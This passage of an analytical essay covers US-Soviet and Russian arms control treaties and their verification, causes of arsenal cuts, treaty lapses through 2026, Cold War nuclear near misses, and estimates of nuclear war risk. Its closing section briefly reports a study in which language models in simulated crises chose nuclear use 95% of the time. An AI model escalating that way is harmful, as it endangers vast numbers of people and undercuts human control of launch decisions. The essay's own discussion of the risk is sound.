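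Those totals exclude weapons that no longer existed. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate that states had built more than 125,000 warheads by 2013, and that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia had built 97% of them.

Washington and Moscow negotiated a series of agreements over the same decades, and officials often credit these with shrinking the arsenals. If the officials are right, hostile governments can reduce the danger without the world authority that Russell thought they would need.

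### What each agreement covered

Most of the agreements dealt with strategic weapons, meaning the long-range missiles and bombers that each superpower could use to attack the other's homeland. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces, and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What it left out |
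|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Their own satellites, air samples and underwater microphones | Underground tests and all existing weapons |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years | Satellites | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | Defences against shorter-range missiles |
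| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites, and radio signals from missile tests | Stored and short-range warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and the warheads themselves |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each | Satellites, exchanges of data, and inspectors | Stored and short-range warheads |
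| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors, with inspectors only once the treaty is in force | Experiments without a chain reaction, and existing weapons |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Stored and short-range warheads |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban allowed underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. At the time, it was hard to tell a small underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year, the United States wanted seven, and they settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban ended most radioactive fallout, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere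 for years. It didn't do much to slow weapons development. Well over half of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place after the ban.

The ABM Treaty restricted weapons that only shoot down other weapons, but even a modest defence of this kind makes striking first more attractive. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival can intercept 100. That defence is nearly useless if the country launches all its missiles. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 of them on the ground, it can intercept all the rest. The country's obvious response is to build more missiles.

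### Counting from space

Before 1960 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could check whether the other was keeping to a limit on missiles without sending inspectors, and Moscow refused to let them in. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each country open its skies to the other's reconnaissance aircraft, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet territory anyway from 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite returned film covering more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together.

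By 1972 both superpowers had satellites that could observe the other's weapons without its permission. Both valued these satellites, so in SALT I and the ABM Treaty each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them. This let each side check the other's compliance without sending inspectors, and so avoided the inspection problem of 1946.

Satellites could photograph missile silos, which took many months to dig, and submarines in dock, but they couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. SALT I therefore limited silos and submarines but not warheads, just as engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States converted 550 of its land-based missiles from one warhead to three, which added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. It also put about ten on each of its newer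 submarine missiles. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s, and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

These missiles also made crises more dangerous. In the earlier example of rivals with 800 single-warhead missiles each, an attacker whose warheads each had a 50% chance of destroying a silo had to fire all 800 missiles to destroy 400 silos. With three warheads on each missile, it could destroy as many with 267 missiles and keep 533 in reserve. A treaty that froze the number of silos did not prevent this and may have encouraged it, since extra warheads were the permitted way to add firepower.

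SALT II counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads ever tested on that type, because each side could watch the other's missile tests. President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments still broadly observed it until 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of its limits.

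### Inspectors on the ground

Counting missiles on site had always been technically possible, but Soviet policy had to change before it could happen. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military and cared less about secrecy than any of his predecessors. In 1986 his government accepted foreign inspectors at large military exercises, and the 1987 INF Treaty let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. The treaty also let the Americans keep a permanent team at the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets at the gates of one at Magna in Utah.

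American officials had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but they backed down when it seemed that the Soviet Union might agree, because American intelligence agencies and weapons firms had secrets of their own and did not want Soviet inspectors to visit.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by June 1991, but the treaty let them remove the nuclear warheads first. Thirty years later, some of the warheads from the American cruise missiles reportedly still had not been dismantled, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*.

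New START had the most direct method of counting deployed warheads. The host told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at a base. The inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened its front section, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects and could use a radiation detector to test any that the host said was not nuclear.

Such checks can discourage cheating even when they cover very few missiles. The treaty allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and each inspection examined one missile at random, the chance of catching it would have been 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, in the first year and 88% within two. A country that overloaded only 1% of its missiles would probably have gone undetected for years, but it would have gained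 almost nothing.

### Whether the treaties caused the fall

The official American figures allow a rough test, because they show the stockpile at the end of each fiscal year.

| Years | American stockpile | Change | Agreements at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1987 | 31,255 to 23,575 | −25% | SALT I and II, from 1972 |
| 1990–1993 | 21,392 to 11,511 | −46% | INF in force, START signed but not in force |
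| 1994–2002 | 10,979 to 10,457 | −5% | START in force from December 1994 |
| 2002–2007 | 10,457 to 5,709 | −45% | START, and the Moscow Treaty from 2003 |
| 2010–2023 | 5,066 to 3,748 | −26% | New START in force from 2011 |

The timing of changes in the American stockpile makes it harder to credit the treaties for reducing it. The total started falling five years before SALT I, then rose by about a tenth between 1971 and 1974. It hardly changed while the United States was carrying out the START cuts. START required the country to remove warheads from missiles and bombers but not to destroy them, and many went into storage.

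The steepest fall came without a treaty. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and American officials began to worry about who controlled thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take short-range ones off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The American stockpile dropped by 5,300 weapons in the next fiscal year, and by 2023 the number of American short-range weapons had fallen by more than 90%.

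The cuts were fast, but neither government had any right to check what the other did. Estimates of Russia's remaining short-range warheads still range from 1,000 to 2,000.

The second steep fall came under President George W. Bush. His Moscow Treaty limited deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it had no inspections of its own and did not cover weapons in storage. Bush separately decided to cut the whole stockpile nearly in half.

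No treaty has ever limited the British or French arsenals, yet both shrank by around half. France went from about 540 warheads in 1992 to about 300, and Britain from about 500 in the 1970s to about 225. A general mood of disarmament may have influenced both countries, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that much of the fall in the superpowers' arsenals would have happened without treaties once the Soviet threat had gone.

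Cost mattered too, particularly in Russia, which couldn't afford to maintain the Soviet arsenal after 1991. The United States paid for much of the dismantling of missiles and submarines. Under a 1993 agreement, it also spent two decades buying reactor fuel that Russia made from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it from old warheads. These purchases gave Russia a commercial reason to destroy bombs.

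In the years before 1986, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had treaties without a thaw in relations. The Soviet stockpile is estimated to have roughly doubled between 1975 and 1985, while both governments broadly kept to the SALT limits. Better relations without a treaty led to far larger cuts than these treaties did.

The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the fall in warheads, but the treaties explain more of the fall in the missiles and bombers that could deliver them, and most of what each side knew about the other. The INF Treaty, signed two years before the Berlin Wall fell, removed a whole class of missiles that neither side would have given up alone. Under START, both countries cut up bombers and blew up silos, which mattered because stored warheads are much less dangerous in a crisis than warheads on missiles. The treaties may also have made it easier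 to cut weapons they didn't cover. Bush announced such cuts two months after signing START, when the United States had already learned a good deal about Soviet forces from inspectors.

### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He wanted defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

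The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia for five years of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. It has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads against Ukraine, most recently in May 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). It is also building a base for the missile in Belarus.

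Inspections under New START stopped well before its limits lapsed. Both governments suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* records that Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. That was one below the warhead limit, although the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry. On 21 February 2023, a year into the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections nobody could check this by looking inside its missiles.

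The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the main limits after the treaty expired, to leave time for talks. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) criticises President Trump for not taking up the offer. His officials wanted a new agreement that included China, which had refused three-way talks since he first proposed them in 2019. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

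An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, says the treaty's lapse left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in half a century. This is slightly overstated, because SALT I expired in 1977 and SALT II never became binding, so for the next decade no treaty in force limited either side's missiles or bombers. But in 1977 both governments announced that they would keep to the expired limits while they negotiated. Putin proposed a similar arrangement in 2025. Accepting it would have done the United States little harm for a year or so, though without inspections it would have had to rely on Russia's word and American satellites.

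This record counts against the claim that rival states must go on arming until they fight. Governments that had spent decades preparing for nuclear war with each other accepted limits, let in inspectors and destroyed working weapons, even though no higher authority enforced the treaties. But a government could leave the INF Treaty with six months' notice and New START with three, so the agreements lasted only as long as both sides wanted them. A treaty can therefore lower the hazard rate for some years, but it may not keep it low.

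The cuts also left enough weapons to cause a catastrophe. The estimate that famine would leave more than 5 billion people short of food assumed a war with about 4,400 weapons. Russia and the United States still have about 8,100 in their military stockpiles, and roughly 2,100 warheads worldwide are on high alert.

### What governments are building now

The United States and Russia could now quickly exceed New START's old limits by deploying weapons the treaty did not cover. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has 1,930 warheads in reserve, more than it has deployed, so it could add many to its existing missiles. Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in reserve. Neither country's stockpile changed much in 2025. SIPRI expects both to deploy more warheads in the coming years, but the treaty expired too recently to tell whether its loss is the reason.

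China's build-up began while New START was still in force, and no treaty had ever limited its arsenal. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris put that arsenal at about 250 warheads. It now has about 620 and is growing faster than any other country's. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north, and by 2030 it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. Even with 1,000 warheads, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of either country's.

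China is probably expanding its arsenal partly to ensure that it could still retaliate after a first strike. An arsenal of 250 warheads looks less secure once the other side has accurate missiles and is building defences, and Kristensen and Norris warned in 2013 that American missile defences could push China towards missiles with several warheads. The United States now plans a much larger system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The ABM Treaty was meant to stop this spiral, although China might have expanded its arsenal anyway as it grew richer and its rivalry with the United States deepened.

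France reduced its arsenal unilaterally and is now expanding it unilaterally. In March 2026 President Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in warheads and that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. Britain raised its warhead ceiling in 2021, from a planned 180 to 260.

The ban on testing has also weakened. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. American officials allege that China carried out a nuclear explosion of about 10 tonnes in June 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, repeated the charge in a presentation at the United Nations in October and argued that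 the treaty's monitoring can't verify a ban on all explosions, however small. The American mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" when it announced the event.

Yeaw has a point about very small tests. The sensor network is designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tonnes anywhere in the world, and 10 tonnes is a hundredth of that. But the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out that the treaty would allow short-notice inspections of suspicious sites once the United States and the other holdouts ratify it. Calling the norm an illusion also goes too far, since only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, even though the treaty has never been in force.

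There were some hopeful signs. American officials said they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and the alleged test. CNN reported in October that China had proposed exchanging visits between weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied the report.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had met as a group. They issued a short declaration, which the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. Nuclear weapons are the last of its four points, after reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing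 proliferation.

The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin contained no weapons limits, timetable or means of verification. Putin said afterwards that it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Reagan and Gorbachev first declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022 and named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, but within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and was hinting at nuclear use. The words alone are therefore a poor predictor of what governments will do. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director,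 Daryl Kimball, calls the new declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the five powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament.

China has long said that it will not join arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The most hopeful detail, reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), is that Xi did not repeat this condition before the meeting. But according to Trump that morning, China says it would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which is much the same condition. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China has. Trump said that a country needs only about ten, which is roughly Waltz's view, but that reductions on that scale would be hard for him to make.

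At the start of December the United States was still not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries start by agreeing to warn each other before missile tests. China rejects new agreements of this kind, but it voluntarily gave notice of two tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be for all three to promise voluntarily to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept this, because it is unlikely to exceed that number even with every launcher loaded. Without inspectors, though, the promise would have the same weakness as SALT I, because satellites could count most of the launchers but not the warheads on them.

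## What close calls and eight decades without nuclear war show

Treaties cut the number of warheads, but many are still on high alert, and a false warning or a mistaken order could lead a government to fire some of them. This hasn't happened, perhaps because the controls work, or perhaps because several mistakes happened to end well. We can use records and memoirs released since the 1990s to examine whether a planned safeguard or luck stopped individual mistakes.

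### The bomber crash at Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of nearly 4 million tonnes of TNT, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes what happened, using a review and an internal film from Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the bombs' electrical and safety systems. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that only the crew was supposed to remove, using a cord in the cockpit. The first bomb then went through the steps of a deliberate drop. Its generator came on, pressure switches closed as it fell, its parachute opened, and a switch sent the firing signal on impact. The bomb didn't explode because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

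The popular version of the 1961 Goldsboro accident comes from a memo in which Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that three of the four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). But a February 1961 analysis in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) found that the last switch on the first bomb worked as it should. The second bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts, and a battery it needed had never started, so the bomb was not close to exploding.

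A designed safeguard therefore prevented the explosion, but it was not very reliable. Sandia's engineers said the same type of switch had operated by accident in about thirty other incidents. Jones thought a short circuit during the break-up could have armed the bomb.

An explosion would have killed a great many people, but it might not have started a war. A 1959 Sandia study had warned that the military might mistake an accident for the start of a surprise attack. Wellerstein doubts the military would have done so here, because a single bomb in North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would have been an odd way for the Soviet Union to start an attack.

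### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American crews dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decides that war has begun and orders the torpedo prepared, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saves the world by refusing his consent.

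This story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team and whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that they would die but would sink the enemy. But in Orlov's account, which mentions no vote or veto, Savitsky controlled his anger, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface.

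The National Security Archive published a different reconstruction in 2022, in which the danger came after B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Arkhipov told a conference in 1997 that American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But he couldn't get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

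The evidence for this version is not strong either. Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov and the other crew members who left accounts didn't see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did see it, but in his talk he left out his own role and avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo. He described only a hypothetical case in which a dazzled captain dives by instinct and then assumes he is at war. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 did not mention the incident.

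In both versions, designed safeguards did little. The United States had sent Moscow a description of its signals, but Soviet captains later said that nobody had passed it on to them. The blocked stairway was chance. It is harder to say whether Arkhipov's presence was, because the navy had chosen to send a senior officer with the brigade, but he could as easily have sailed on one of the other three submarines.

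### The NORAD false alarm, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

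Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told President Carter how officers had recognized that a missile warning was false. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up nothing. The warning satellites had detected no launches either. Officers noticed such anomalies within a minute and rejected the warning in less than six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says rejecting it took eight minutes.

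Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in a secret memo that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Because the memo was secret, Brown had less reason than a press officer to play down the incident. The most famous detail, a 3 a.m. call in which Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski heard that 2,200 missiles were coming, may belong to another incident. The National Security Archive placed it in November, while Kimball dates it to a false alarm in June 1980. June seems more likely, because by most accounts the November alarm came in mid-morning.

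Of the four incidents, this one is the best evidence that designed safeguards work. The United States had built several independent sensors so that officers could check one against another, and they did. The sociologist's worry about such systems is that two things go wrong at once. Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that morning or if it had happened during a serious crisis.

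Checking a warning can leave little time to respond, as a smaller alarm five weeks earlier shows. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a 4 a.m. call reporting that a West Coast radar had detected, with high confidence, a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon. The duty officer considered alerting Brown and Brzezinski but decided not to, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom wrote that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

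### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system.

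The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against black space instead of the bright ground. This precaution failed when sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's view and looked like launches.

Petrov had no authority to order a Soviet launch, though popular accounts say he personally prevented one. His report went to his superiors, and ground radars would have had a chance to check the satellite warning. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks the Soviet command would have waited for more evidence. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, was less sure that leaders with a few minutes to decide would have held back. Most of the detail comes from Petrov and one of his commanders, and the relevant Soviet records remain closed.

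The Soviet Union had deliberately put a person between the satellite and the General Staff as a safeguard, but Petrov's scepticism owed more to chance. He was an engineer who had worked on the system's procedures and only occasionally took a shift. He later said that his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey, might have reported an attack.

### Pelopidas on luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argued in "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017) that luck explains part of this record and that scholars and officials tend to leave it out. He calls an outcome lucky when it did not result from the practices meant to control nuclear weapons, either because those practices failed or because something else decided it. The stairway on B-59 fits this definition well, but the radars of 1979 do not. Rendall, drawing on Pelopidas, argues that people reject the claim that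 luck played a part because they take it to mean that skill played none.

Officials have reasons to overlook luck, and some put those reasons in writing. The 1959 Sandia study warned that an accidental explosion could cause public and diplomatic reactions that would reduce military readiness. After the 1979 alarm, *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed diplomats at NATO to stress the safeguards, because ministers were about to decide whether to accept new American missiles in Europe. Soviet commanders kept the B-59 incident secret for decades, and Arkhipov saw its disclosure as part of a plot to defame military leaders. The frankest officials had usually left office. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1962, said forty years later that luck had prevented nuclear war.

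These motives make official reassurance weak evidence by itself, but they don't show that luck decided any particular case. Whether it did depends partly on whether good judgement counts as luck or as part of the system. Brown counted the sensible officers of 1979 as part of the system, since the United States had chosen and trained them. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union could claim credit for Petrov. A fairer test is whether the incident would still have ended safely with a typical colleague in the person's place. The 1979 incident almost certainly would have, because dozens of people could see that the sensors were blank, but nobody knows whether the one on B-59 would have.

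### What near misses are evidence of

The usual reply to Pelopidas is that a long list of near misses without a war is evidence of many layers of protection. In 2017, Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed 37 episodes and concluded that prudence and good safeguards explain the record better than luck does.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an incident becomes a disaster only if four independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. Then 10,000 incidents would produce, on average, one disaster and nine very close calls in which only the last safeguard holds. If we knew of thirty calls that close and no disaster, it would be hard to believe that the last safeguard fails one time in ten, because such a safeguard would have only about a 4% chance of holding thirty times in a row.

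But safeguards don't always fail independently. At Goldsboro, the break-up of one aircraft set off nearly the whole firing sequence, so several safeguards gave little more protection than one. It is also unclear in how many incidents only one safeguard remained. Sagan and Waltz drew opposite lessons from much the same incidents, and a longer list would not have settled their dispute. Evidence about how many independent things still had to go wrong in each incident would help, but the archives contain it for only a few cases.

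The list is also skewed toward American incidents, which are better documented because the United States declassifies more. Even in the United States, historians did not learn of a false alarm in May 1980 until 2012. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) introduces records of other false reports from the same period, of more than a thousand missiles. Very little has come out about China, Pakistan or North Korea.

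### What 81 years without nuclear war can tell us

We can also ignore the incidents and use only the fact that there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Suppose somebody in 1945 had thought constant yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 3% equally plausible. To update, they would multiply the starting weight on each risk by the chance of having no war over this period if that risk were correct, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

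| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Starting weight | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 64% |
| 1% | 44% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 8% | 33% | 6% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 3%, which now looks about eleven times less plausible than 0.1%. It favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, so someone who had good reasons to think 1% five times as likely as 0.1% should still think it more than twice as likely. Favouring 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one would take about 331 years without nuclear war in total, a point we would reach in the 2270s.

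The record can't show which of those two risks is right, and the difference matters a great deal over a few centuries. But the record does make it hard to defend forecasts like the one Snow made in 1960, which implied a risk well above 3%.

### Laplace's rule

If an event has not happened in n trials, a rule devised by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, 81 years without nuclear war give a chance of 1 in 83, or about 1.2%, for next year.

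The rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, we thought every yearly risk from 0 to 100% equally likely. That is a strange assumption about nuclear war, because it implies a 50% chance of one in the first year. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100%, gives a yearly risk of about 0.6%. With so few data, the choice of assumption changes the estimate by a factor of two.

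The rule's more serious weakness is that it treats all years as alike. Suppose that ten of the 81 years each carried a 5% risk of nuclear war and the other 71 each carried a 0.1% risk. The world would have had about a 56% chance of avoiding nuclear war, and the average risk would have been 0.7% a year. That average would be far too low for a year like 1962 and too high for a quiet year.

The danger from accidents is probably lower than it was in 1961. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on constant airborne alert in 1968, after further crashes in Spain and Greenland. In the late 1960s it also adopted a standard limiting the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons, to one in a million. But Sandia's experts found in the 1970s that they could not calculate whether existing weapons met such standards, and four types needed urgent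 review. William Stevens, a former Sandia official whose history the National Security Archive published, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The danger of deliberate use may be rising, because treaties are gone and a third large arsenal is growing.

Laplace's rule also shows why counting near misses alone reveals little about the risk of nuclear war. Suppose there have been ten near misses in 81 years and none led to war. The rule puts the chance that the next one does at 1 in 12, and with ten every 81 years, the estimated yearly risk is about 1.0%. If historians then discover thirty more, near misses are four times as common, but the chance that the next one leads to war falls to 1 in 42, so the estimated yearly risk rises only to about 1.2%.

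### Worlds with nobody left to count

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be examined. If nuclear war always killed everyone, every living historian would see a past without one, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1% or 3%. On one view, we could then learn nothing about the risk from that record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on extinction risks.

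The effect is small here because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them. Even the estimate that an all-out war would leave more than 5 billion people short of food implies many survivors. Suppose one nuclear war in ten killed everyone. With a 1% yearly risk of war, 44% of possible worlds would have had no war by now, and another 50% would have had a war with survivors. Among the worlds that still have people, 47% would have had no war, compared with 44% of all worlds. With a 3% yearly risk, the figure rises from 8% to 9%. Either way, avoiding war until now is about five times as likely with a 1% risk as with a 3% risk.

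A terrible war would leave fewer people alive, so a randomly chosen person would be more likely to live in a world that had avoided one. If war halved a world's population, the 47% would become 64% and the 9% would become 17%. That weakens the evidence against a high risk but does not remove it. The correction is much larger for wars that would cause extinction, so we can learn less from the record about those.

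### Expert estimates

Experts can use information that the bare record leaves out, but their estimates often concern different events. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, including one by terrorists, at 29%. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, instead estimated the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to all-out war.

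In a larger survey published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the forecasters' was 1%.

| Source | Event | Roughly equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 3.4% |
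| Hellman, 2008 | All-out war after a crisis like that of 1962 | 0.02–0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024, forecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The figures are more compatible than they look, since a single terrorist bomb would count in the first row but not in the others. The last two rows do disagree, because both groups answered the same question. The forecasters have the better record on events that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record on nuclear wars. The chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1945 would be 96% at the forecasters' yearly risk and 82% at the experts', so the absence of one doesn't show which group is right. The lack of a nuclear attack in the decade after Lugar's survey doesn't refute his specialists either, since on average they had thought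 that outcome 71% likely.

Formal models don't narrow the range much. Rendall estimates that the risk is nearer one in a hundred than one in a million, relying on a 2013 model of war through false alarms by Anthony Barrett and colleagues. The model's result depends on how often leaders would fire on a false warning, and the only data on that are a few occasions when nobody did.

### Automation in warning and command

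In 1979 and 1983, people caught machines' false warnings of attack, so automating more of the work might remove the human judgment that caught them. Much of the recent alarm is about AI systems that would decide whether to launch. In a King's College London study published in 2026, language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. Political leaders trust their own judgement and guard their power, American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep launch decisions in human hands. A review of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since China would be unlikely to publish such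 a request. The argument about leaders is stronger, but the Soviet Union is a partial exception. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a deep bunker pass launch orders to the missile force if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions had occurred. Soviet leaders kept people in the process but gave up much of their own control, because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond.

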